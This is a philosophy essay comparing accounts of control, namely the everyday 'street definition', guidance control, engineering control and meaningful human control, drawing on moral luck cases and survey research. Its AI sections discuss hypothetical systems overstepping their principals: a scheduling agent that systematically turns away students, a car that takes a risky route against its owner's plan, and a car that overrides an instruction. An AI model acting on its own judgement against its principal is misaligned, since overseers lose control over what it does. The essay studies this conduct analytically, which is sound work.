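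In *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, Vallentyne (2010) treats responsibility for outcomes as a matter of degree. Roughly, an agent is responsible for an outcome to the extent that her choice raised its chance, if she knew it would. Someone who punctures a tyre in excellent condition is more responsible for the flat than someone who punctures one in very poor condition. Vallentyne is suspicious of tests like Fischer and Ravizza's, which depend on what would have happened in circumstances that never arose.

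Vallentyne's baseline is the chance of the outcome just before the agent chose. If the woman was as likely to press as not, the chance of green was 0.25, and pressing raised it by 0.25. But if she was 90 per cent likely to press because she was callous, the chance of green was already 0.45, and pressing raised it by only 0.05. On this rough version of the view, her callousness makes her less responsible for the gas. In a deterministic world, nobody would be responsible for any outcome, which he accepts. The street definition avoids both results by comparing pressing with not pressing, which gives a difference of 0.5 however likely she was to press.

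### Two drivers with bad brakes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes two drivers who forget to have their brakes checked. Both cars' brakes fail, but only one driver has a child in his path. Let's change the case so that the drivers, Karl and Stefan, are reckless instead of forgetful. Both have known for months that their brakes were going, and Karl hits the child. As with the two drunk drivers, most people would blame him more, although the control principle implies that luck shouldn't matter. Thomas Nagel called this resultant luck, to distinguish it from luck in our circumstances, our characters and the causes of our choices.

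On Fischer and Ravizza's account, Karl can be responsible for the child's injuries. He decided to keep driving through ordinary deliberation, and if he had gone to the garage instead, he wouldn't have hit the child. Stefan isn't responsible for any injuries, because there weren't any. So Karl has guidance control over a consequence and Stefan doesn't, because of where a child happened to be.

The street definition treats the two men alike. Karl didn't want to hit anyone, and when he pressed the pedal, the car didn't do what he wanted. At that moment he had no control over whether he hit the child. But both men had control over the state of their brakes. Suppose that bad brakes raise the chance of hitting somebody on an ordinary drive from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. Either man could have had the lower risk by paying a garage to fix his brakes, but neither did.

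Anyone who accepts the control principle therefore has a reason to prefer the street definition here. This is surprising, because explaining responsibility is supposed to be the main strength of reason-responsive accounts. Their defenders can borrow a distinction that the encyclopedia attributes to Michael Zimmerman, on which Karl is responsible for more things than Stefan but not to a greater degree. Guidance control would then determine what Karl is responsible for, and the risk he chose to run would help determine how much blame he deserves. Reasons would still matter to the blame, since we might excuse Stefan if he had a phobia of garages as strong as Fred's fear of leaving his house.

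Vallentyne supports this division with an example in which two people throw identical rocks at a window. A gust of wind blows one rock off course, and the other breaks the glass. He argues that blame shouldn't depend on the wind, but that the person who broke the window may be the only one who has to pay for it. The law is less consistent. Courts in the United States generally punish murder more severely than attempted murder, but the Model Penal Code, a set of recommendations for American criminal law, recommends the same punishment for some attempts as for the completed crimes.

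All of this treats luck as a lack of control, as nearly everyone who writes on moral luck does. Hales (2019), in *Moral Luck and Control*, thinks this is a mistake. He argues that on every available account of control, including Shepherd's, the more control someone has over an outcome, the less chancy the outcome is. Moral luck should then occur only where control is low and chance is high, but he finds examples of it in other cases.

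Chris Kyle, an American sniper with 160 confirmed kills, hit a man in Iraq from 2,100 yards and called it a "straight-up luck shot". Hales thinks that Kyle had very high control but was still very likely to miss. Hales also discusses the identical twins Jack and Oskar Yufe, whose parents separated in 1933, when the boys were six months old. Jack grew up Jewish in Trinidad, while Oskar went to Germany and became an enthusiastic member of the Hitler Youth. Neither boy had any control over where he grew up, but Hales argues that this was not a matter of chance, and nor was what a boy would become in each place.

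Kyle's case depends on what we say he controlled. Hales compares it with a hole-in-one in golf, for which he gives odds of 2,500 to 1 for a professional and 12,500 to 1 for an amateur. On Shepherd's measure, the professional has about five times as much control over getting a hole-in-one as the amateur, but still only about 0.0004. The professional has much more control over his swing and over getting the ball near the flag. Kyle likewise had excellent control over his rifle and much less over whether he hit a man more than a mile away. He could presumably have hit the side of a house reliably from the same distance. A person can therefore have little control over a very precise result and a lot over a less precise one, which is a reply to Hales's objection that if even experts at their best lack control, then nobody controls anything.

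The twins show that someone can lack control over something that isn't a matter of chance. So does the driver whose steering has jammed hard left, since her car is certain to go left and she can't stop it. Hales himself says that nobody controls the sunrise and that it involves almost no chance. But these cases count against his premise that less control always means more chance, not against the definition of moral luck. If we drop the premise, the twins are ordinary examples of moral luck, because neither controlled where he grew up.

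Hales also claims that if determinism is true, nobody has any control over the outcomes of their actions, because each outcome already has a probability of 1. The street definition doesn't imply this, because it could still be true that Ines's dart would have hit the 5 if she had aimed at it.

### An employee who uses his judgement

Control over people is often defined as getting one's orders carried out. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) quotes a military definition of control as a commander's authority over some of what subordinate organisations do, and a management definition of it as the process by which managers make sure their staff implement the intended strategies. But people can give orders that don't express what they want.

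Suppose Gwen runs a small publishing company and tells her assistant, Tariq, to send every book to the cheapest printer. For 80 books out of 100, this is what she would want if she knew all the facts. For the other 20, a problem she hasn't foreseen, such as a strike or a bad batch of paper, makes it a mistake. An assistant who took her literally would obey her 100 times and get her what she wants 80 times. Tariq notices 15 of the 20 problems and uses another printer for those books. He also switches printers for 3 of the other 80 because he imagines a problem. So he obeys her 82 times and gets her what she wants 92 times.

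Gwen has less control over whether Tariq follows her instructions than she would with an assistant who took them literally, but she has more control over how the printing turns out. Both Gwen and the gunman depend on another person's responsiveness to reasons. The gunman gave Hannah the reason himself, while Gwen needs Tariq to notice reasons she hasn't thought of.

His judgement helps her only while he uses it for her purposes. If he starts choosing a more expensive printer because it treats its workers better, he is still responding to reasons, and perhaps to better ones than Gwen's, but she has lost some of her control over the printing. On a reason-responsive account, he has control over his own conduct either way. This explains why, if Gwen tells him to send out a book he knows is libellous, he can't excuse himself by saying he was only following instructions. The street definition explains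 why we can blame Gwen too, since the book goes out because she wants it to.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes how managers usually keep control of work they delegate. A manager sets goals and limits beforehand and assesses the results afterwards, without intervening in between. This works partly because employees gradually absorb what the organisation cares about, and partly because the manager can ask employees whether they see why something matters and correct them if they don't. Baum and colleagues argue that neither works reliably with AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps towards a goal by themselves.

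### Engineering control and meaningful human control

Engineers usually define control without mentioning anyone's judgement. Chin and colleagues quote a textbook formulation in which the purpose of a control system is to make an output behave in a desired way by manipulating an input. In a car's cruise control, the output is the speed and the input is the throttle. If the driver sets the speed to 60 miles an hour and a hill slows the car to 57, the controller measures the shortfall of 3 and opens the throttle in proportion. If the controller did only this, the car would settle slightly below 60 on a long hill, because the controller needs some shortfall to keep the throttle open. Engineers therefore add a correction that grows for as long as the shortfall lasts.

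Cruise control is very close to the street definition of control, with a set speed representing what the driver wants. A good controller brings the car to whatever speed she sets, even uphill or into the wind, whether or not that speed is sensible.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more demanding standard, called meaningful human control, which adapts guidance control to machines. Baum and colleagues present it as having two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must be such that it would have behaved differently if the relevant reasons of the relevant people had been different. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or operating the system must understand what it can do and be in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for it. These conditions roughly correspond to Fischer and Ravizza's requirements that a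 mechanism respond to reasons and be the agent's own, but here the mechanism is partly outside any human being, so somebody has to answer for it.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish two kinds of reason that a machine might track. Proximal reasons are close in time to a particular action and narrow in scope, such as a reason to brake now. Distal reasons are more remote and general, and include plans, values and the commitments that come with a job. Mecacci's example is a dual-mode vehicle, which can drive itself or be driven by a person.

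Suppose Elena is tired and has her small son in the back, so she plans to get home safely rather than quickly. The car brakes for a cyclist, gives way at a junction and slows for every bend. But it takes the mountain road in freezing rain because that route is nine minutes shorter. It would have taken the same road if she had been rushing to catch a flight. The car tracks the proximal reasons but not her plan for the trip.

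Under the street definition, Elena also had no control over the route, because it would have been the same whatever she wanted. This is true even though she may get home safely and be delighted with the car. An engineer could reach the same conclusion by treating the route as an output that doesn't depend on the right input. All three approaches give the same result because Elena's plan is both something she wants and a good reason to take the valley road.

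The two accounts can give different answers when Elena wants something she shouldn't. Suppose she tells the car to do 60 past a school at home time because she doesn't want to miss the start of a football match. If the car obeys, she controls its speed on the street definition, and an engineer would find nothing wrong with the controller. If it slows down anyway, she has lost control of its speed, but the car has responded to a much better reason than hers. Whether it is then under meaningful human control depends on whose reasons it has to track.

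### Whose reasons should a machine track?

Herman Veluwenkamp argues that the relevant reasons are normative and not merely motivating. On his view, a car that responds only to what motivates its owner isn't under meaningful human control. His view therefore favours the car that slows down outside the school.

Veluwenkamp also raises the difficulty that some normative reasons may not belong to anyone in particular. The children's safety is a reason for anybody to slow down, so a car that tracked it would slow down whether it was carrying Elena, someone else or no one. Its good behaviour wouldn't show that Elena or anyone else was in control of it, or help us decide who should answer for the car when something went wrong.

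Baum and colleagues reply that people have many of their reasons because of their roles. They describe a research-group lead whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. The agent has a sound local reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week it mostly turns away students who want supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice. Her commitment to her students gives her, as their supervisor, a reason to object to this pattern. If the agent tracks that reason, it is clear whose reason it is tracking.

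To prevent the pattern by checking every message, she would have to do most of the work herself. Baum and colleagues recommend that she give the agent a "normative agenda" in advance, setting out its purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh, and when it has to hand a decision back to her. She would later review what it had done and revise the agenda. This is much the same method as the manager's, except that she has to write down more of what an employee would pick up on his own.

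The appeal to roles works well when one person clearly has the relevant job, but less well on the road, where Elena has duties as the car's user, the manufacturer has duties as its maker, and the highway authority has duties of its own. We may be able to infer from these roles that all of their reasons matter, but not which ones the car should follow when they conflict. Baum and colleagues accept that their answer covers only systems that have a principal, a person on whose behalf the system acts and whose role makes the reasons hers.

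Much of this dispute repeats the disagreement between the two definitions of control. Under the tracking condition, as under the street definition, control depends on whether a thing would have behaved differently if something about a person had been different. If the thing must track her motivating reasons, the condition is close to the street definition, with her plans and values counted among her wants. If it must track normative reasons, the condition is closer to a reason-responsive account. But Fischer and Ravizza were describing an agent's control over her own conduct, so a car's responsiveness to reasons could just as well be evidence that the car controls itself.

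The tracing condition is meant to keep a human involved. The street definition has no equivalent, so Elena can control a car without knowing how it works. Baum and colleagues go further than the tracing condition and say the person who sets the agenda has to answer for what the agent does even if she wasn't at fault, because she could have taken precautions earlier. This resembles the case against Karl, who could have gone to the garage. But Karl ignored a danger he knew about, whereas a careful research-group lead might have to answer for a mistake she did her best to prevent. Her position therefore involves moral luck, which Baum and colleagues treat as one of the objections they have to answer.

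### Setting goals and achieving them

Machines may also be controllers. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) defines an entity as having causal control over its actions if its intentional states, such as its beliefs and desires, are the difference-making causes of those actions. List thinks we should credit an AI system with such states if treating it as an agent explains its behaviour well. On this view, a self-driving car that brakes because it takes a shape ahead to be a cyclist could have causal control over its braking.

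List's condition doesn't mention responsiveness to reasons, and Nora meets it, since what her hands do depends on what she wants. Yet List says that someone acting out of compulsion presumably lacks free will. If Nora lacks it, that must be because she fails another of List's conditions, that the agent has alternative possibilities to choose from. A condition of control that resembles the street definition is therefore not enough on its own to excuse her.

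Chin and colleagues define control, for people, organisations and machines alike, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that aren't a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, since it would happen anyway, and nobody controls whether their ticket wins a fair lottery. Chin and colleagues also shift attention away from control over particular things. A farmer who can't cook will go hungry after an excellent harvest, however well he controls his fields. On this view, the most important figure for Gwen is the 92 books that turn out as she wants, not the 82 instructions that Tariq follows.

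The rule against foregone conclusions excludes some of the same cases as the "whichever" clause in the street definition, but it is weaker. Suppose a gun can hit only one target, which it never misses. Hitting that target isn't a foregone conclusion, because somebody has to fire the gun, and the gunner can hit it reliably. She therefore meets Chin and colleagues' requirements for that goal. On the street definition, she controls whether the shell hits the target but not where it lands, because she couldn't have sent it anywhere else.

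In another way their definition is more demanding, because it covers setting goals as well as achieving them. Chin and colleagues count the inability to change a goal as one way of losing control. This applies to Nora, who is brilliant at achieving her goals but can't give up the goal of stealing. Their account doesn't mention reasons here, but it may still need them. A woman who rolled dice every hour to choose new goals would be able to change her goals, but she would hardly be in better control of her life than Nora. Chin and colleagues also count it as a failure when someone replaces productive goals with unproductive ones. To apply that test, we have to judge which goals are worth having, which means considering the reasons for and against them.

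## Whether the everyday idea of control leaves reasons out

The street definition is named for ordinary dealings, so it implies a claim about how people think and talk. Ordinary usage only partly supports that claim. We say that somebody controls a car or a company without asking about her reasons, but most of us would say that Nora can't control her stealing, although her thefts go just as she wants. Surveys are better evidence than one writer's sense of English usage, and psychologists have run many relevant ones.

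Most of the studies ask about free will, responsibility or ability. Philosophers often use "free will" to mean whatever control responsibility requires, so the answers are only indirect evidence about control. *Responsibility Without Freedom?* (Vierkant, Deutschländer and colleagues, 2019) showed how risky it is to draw conclusions about control from them. Its 133 respondents read about Matthias, who picks one of two job contracts or one of two pens, either after careful thought or on the spur of the moment. One group rated how free his action was from 0 to 100, and another rated how responsible he was. On average, respondents rated him less free when he had thought carefully than when he chose on the spur of the moment (64 against 72), but more responsible (88 against 72).

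Nearly two thirds of the drop in freedom ratings comes from one pair of scenarios, in which Matthias needs a pen for an unimportant note and either ponders two very different pens or just takes one. Some respondents may have thought he was dithering. The rise in responsibility ratings is steadier, between 13 and 18 points in every pair. Weighing reasons would therefore seem to reduce control if we measured control by freedom ratings, and to increase it if we used responsibility ratings. Neither result directly tests Fischer and Ravizza's account, because it requires only an ability to respond to reasons, which Matthias presumably had when he just took a pen. Figdor and Phelan (2015) also found that people don't think free will is necessary for responsibility, which is another reason not to use either rating as a measure of control.

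### What people mention when asked

In *From Uncaused Will to Conscious Choice*, Monroe and Malle (2009) asked 201 students at the University of Oregon to explain briefly what it means to have free will. Of the 180 who gave usable answers, 65 per cent mentioned making a decision or choice, 33 per cent doing what one wants, and 29 per cent being free from internal or external constraints. Only 6 per cent mentioned being in control of one's actions, and 4 per cent mentioned a rational thought process. Monroe later reported in In-Mind, an online psychology magazine, that people interviewed outside the university gave the same three main answers.

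Eight times as many students mentioned wants as mentioned rational thought, which seems to support the street definition. But people leave out what they take for granted. Someone asked what driving is probably won't say that the driver has to be awake, and a student who wrote about making choices may have assumed that the chooser could weigh the options. Nora's compulsion could also count as an internal constraint. If it does, more than a quarter of the students named something that would rule her out.

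Monroe and Malle then told the same students that, according to neuroscientists, neural impulses cause all our behaviour and any feeling of controlling our actions is an illusion. About half rejected this, and the rest split almost evenly between accepting it and wavering. Of the 94 who argued back, 55 per cent appealed to people's ability to choose. One wrote that free will lets you look over your impulses and decide for yourself. That student, at least, was thinking of more than getting what one wants, because they distinguished a person from the impulses that might move that person.

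In later work with Kyle Dillon, Monroe and Malle described human and robotic agents who had committed thefts and other offences. According to In-Mind, they varied whether the agent could choose and whether it had a soul, then asked about free will and blame. Brown University (2014) reported that people attributed free will to agents who could make an intentional and independent choice, whether or not they themselves believed in souls. In *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*, Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) found that moral judgements depended on the agent's ability to choose, not on the judge's general belief in free will. But "choice" is ambiguous in a way that matters here, because Nora can choose between lipstick and nail varnish but not between stealing and going home.

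The best evidence for the street definition comes from research on the word "intentionally" rather than "control". Quillien and German (2021), in *A simple definition of 'intentionally'*, propose that people consider an outcome intentional to the extent that it depended causally on how much the agent wanted it. This is very close to the street definition, and it leaves out whether the want would give way to reasons. In everyday cases, people's judgements of intention closely followed their judgements of causation.

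Philosophers usually grant that the agent's desire caused the result in cases like the nervous climber's. But in one of their six studies, Quillien and German found that ordinary people rate causation in such cases almost as low as intention. If they are right, the "because" in the street definition may already exclude cases where a desire leads to the desired result by a fluke, and the definition would then need less repair than philosophers have thought.

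But both sides agree that Nora steals intentionally, so we can't use an account of "intentionally" to decide whether she controls her stealing. Earlier psychologists listed skill or control as a separate requirement for acting intentionally, to exclude the novice who hits a difficult target by luck. By control they meant something like Ines's skill at darts, and Nora has plenty of that kind of skill.

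### Drugs, scanners and blind spots

Other researchers have described people under some outside influence and asked whether they still have free will. In *What Does "Free Will" Mean?*, Vonasch, Danielson and Mele (2025) tested the biologist Robert Sapolsky's claim that free will requires neurons uninfluenced by anything beyond our control. They recruited 200 Americans online, and the 197 who passed an attention check each judged all five of the study's scenarios in random order.

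| Influence on the person | Has free will | Neither | Lacks free will |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taste in films that he doesn't fully control | 92.4% | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| A gene that makes graduating from college 5% likelier | 79.2% | 11.7% | 9.1% |
| Neurons needed for seeing colour | 73.1% | 10.7% | 16.2% |
| An advertisement for holidays in Hawaii | 87.3% | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| A compliance drug | 17.8% | 5.6% | 76.6% |

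The first four rows count against Sapolsky but don't distinguish between our two definitions. People who choose films they like get what they want and can also respond to reasons. In the fifth scenario, scientists give a very honest man called John a drug that makes him decide to do whatever they suggest. He sees somebody drop a $20 bill and considers returning it, but decides to keep it when the scientists suggest that.

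If "wants" means "decides", the street definition implies that John controls whether he keeps the money. Three quarters of the participants denied that he had free will, so they may have thought it required more than an effective decision. However, John is honest, so he may not have got what he himself wanted. The scientists certainly got what they wanted, and this may have affected the answers, as it may in the manipulation arguments. A better test would leave out the scientists and suppose that John had accidentally taken a drug that gave him an irresistible but perfectly welcome desire to keep the money.

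*Defining free will away* (Nahmias, 2012) reports a survey about a version of the Black and Jones case in which a brain scanner replaces the implanted device and Black's candidate is a Democrat. Again, Black never has to intervene. Nearly 70 per cent of participants agreed that Jones voted of his own free will and that he was responsible, although only a minority thought he could have chosen not to vote for the Democrat. These answers fit guidance control better than they fit the "whichever" clause of the street definition, at least if "wants" means Jones's first inclination.

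Nahmias also thinks that some people believe determinism would rule out free will because they imagine that an action caused by the brain bypasses conscious thought. He says that people who avoid this mistake mostly accept that free will and determinism are compatible, though he gives no figures in this short review. Either definition can explain why bypassing would matter. If Nora's thoughts and wants had no effect on her hand, she would have neither street control nor any responsiveness to reasons. Under her actual compulsion, her wants are still fully effective, and only her deliberation about whether to steal is useless. A study would have to distinguish these two kinds of failure to help us choose between the definitions.

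People may also care about consciousness, which neither definition mentions. Shepherd (2014), in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, asked 166 adults about Jim, who has no conscious vision on his right side but can still respond accurately to things there. Jim punches Larry in the nose. On a scale from 1 to 6, agreement that Jim did so of his own free will averaged above 5 when he consciously saw Larry, and about 4.2 when he didn't. Whether Jim was a proud brawler or a committed pacifist made no significant difference, which is a problem for anyone who would defend the street definition by counting only the wants an agent endorses. The comparison is imperfect, though, because 40 of the 99 people who read that Jim couldn't consciously see Larry still said he was aware of punching him.

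In another experiment, Shepherd compared agents who behaved identically but differed in whether they were conscious. Most participants attributed free will only to the conscious ones. If behaving identically includes responding to reasons in the same way, then neither responding to reasons nor getting one's way is enough for free will as most people understand it.

Hannikainen et al. (2019), in *Conditions for Free Will Across Cultures*, measured perceptions of control. American, European and Middle Eastern participants attributed more control to an agent who was the ultimate source of his action, but this mattered little to Asian participants. Being the ultimate source of an action is a much stronger condition than Fischer and Ravizza's requirement of ownership, but it is closer to that requirement than to anything in the street definition. The regional difference also makes it doubtful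 that there is a single everyday idea of control for a definition to capture.

### Do reasons affect what people think someone can do?

Six experiments published in 2024 bear more directly on the dispute because they vary the reasons a person has. In *Psychological Freedom, Rationality, and the Naive Theory of Reasoning*, Cusimano, Zorrilla and colleagues asked participants whether someone could form a belief, desire or intention, and treated the answers as judgements about control. In one story, a ship's captain believes that a storm is coming and wishes he didn't. He then hears a forecast of clear weather, in one version from a station he knows is reliable and in another from a station he knows is unreliable.

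Participants rated how easily the captain could adopt the belief he wanted, from 1 (extremely difficult) to 7 (extremely easy). Across this and three similar stories, the average rating for a character who thought the matter over was 4.25 with strong evidence and 3.40 with weak evidence. For a character who forgot or ignored the strong evidence, it was 2.63. (The paper gives the sample as 570, but its test statistics imply about 735.) A parallel experiment on desires found a similar pattern. People therefore seem to agree with Hieronymi and McHugh about what Priya can and can't do.

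A defender of the street definition can accept all of this. The captain wants the belief in every version, and good evidence makes him more likely to get it, so the experiment changes his chance of success along with his reasons.

The last two experiments are harder for the street theorist to explain. Participants read about characters facing a storm, a mugger, a shortage of jobs or a daughter's illness, and rated from 1 to 7 whether the characters had "the ability to" do various things. In the fifth experiment, with 580 participants, the ratings for characters who saw their situation accurately were 6.25 for the sensible action, such as handing a bag to the mugger, and 4.36 for the foolish one, such as fighting. When the character irrationally believed that she was stronger than the mugger, or had a similar mistaken belief in another story, the rating for the foolish action rose to 5.04.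 Her body and the mugger were the same in both versions, so if ability meant only that she would fight if she chose to, her beliefs shouldn't have affected the rating.

Answers were more divided than these averages show. When the character's beliefs were accurate, 31 per cent of answers about the foolish option expressed complete agreement that she could take it, and 15 per cent expressed complete disagreement. Cusimano and colleagues suggest that some people never regard pressure as a limit on ability, while others think a reasonable person can't do what she sees no good reason to do. The first group would presumably say that Hannah could have kept her wallet, and the street definition fits their idea of control well.

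The second group doesn't straightforwardly support reason-responsive accounts, either. They thought the character was less able to fight *because* she was sensible. Fischer and Ravizza wouldn't say that being sensible reduced her control, and Wolf's rescuer, who is unable to leave a child in a canal, is no less free as a result. So the experiments are good evidence that many people consider reasons when they judge what someone can do, but not that they would say Nora lacks control.

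To find that out, researchers would have to keep a person's success the same and vary only whether reasons could have changed her aim. They could describe Nora and Paul making the same movements to steal the same lipstick, then ask how much control each had over *how* they stole and over *whether* they stole. None of these experiments does that. The Experimental Philosophy Blog lists a talk by Federico Burdman and Maria Fernanda Rangel on lay views of addiction, called "Not in Control but Still Responsible". The title suggests that some people may separate control from responsibility, which philosophers usually join. I expect most people would say that Nora controlled how she stole but not whether she did, though I could be wrong, as Shepherd was in expecting Jim's character to matter.

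### Does a definition have to match ordinary usage?

Monroe and Malle think human observers partly define free will, so a theory that ignored their idea of it might be about something else. They quote Mele's warning that such a theory could have only a "philosophical fiction" as its subject. They contrast free will with gold, whose chemistry doesn't depend on what people believe about it. Control in a cruise-control system is similar to gold in this respect, since engineers didn't poll drivers before defining it and had no need to. Vonasch and colleagues use Monroe and Malle's reasoning against Sapolsky, arguing that what he calls free will may well not exist, but that this doesn't matter much if nobody else means the same thing by it.

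How far this applies to control depends on what a definition is for. In *Experimental Philosophy Is Here to Stay*, Weigel (2009) argues that when philosophers say they are describing the concept people ordinarily use, ordinary people's intuitions are a proper subject of investigation. The street definition, as its name implies, is meant to describe that ordinary concept. Kearns's formula and Shepherd's success rates are not, and they can be useful for comparing darts players whatever the public thinks. "Guidance control" is a technical term, so Fischer and Ravizza's account doesn't depend on whether anyone uses "control" in quite their way. But they do claim to describe the control that makes people responsible, so judgements about blame matter more to their account than judgements about the word.

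Surveys can't settle even these claims on their own. Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, points out that we can't tell what such findings reveal about a concept without an agreed theory of what it takes to have mastered it, and he doubts that we will get one. For example, the 17.8 per cent of participants who said that John had free will under the compliance drug may have had a different concept from the majority, had the same concept but a different opinion of John, or misread the story. Answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. According to *Experimental Philosophy and the Problem of Free Will* (2011), people tend to say that determinism would undermine responsibility when the question is abstract, but not when they read about a concrete case of wrongdoing.

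Shepherd's position seems about right. He allows that the best theory may have to give up some widely shared intuitions, but he thinks philosophers should know when they are departing from common sense and be able to justify it. A defender of the street definition could justify the departure by arguing that "control" is more useful for comparing skills, machines and people if it leaves out whether anyone's aims respond to reasons. That may be a good reason to adopt the definition, but it doesn't show that this is what people already mean by "control".
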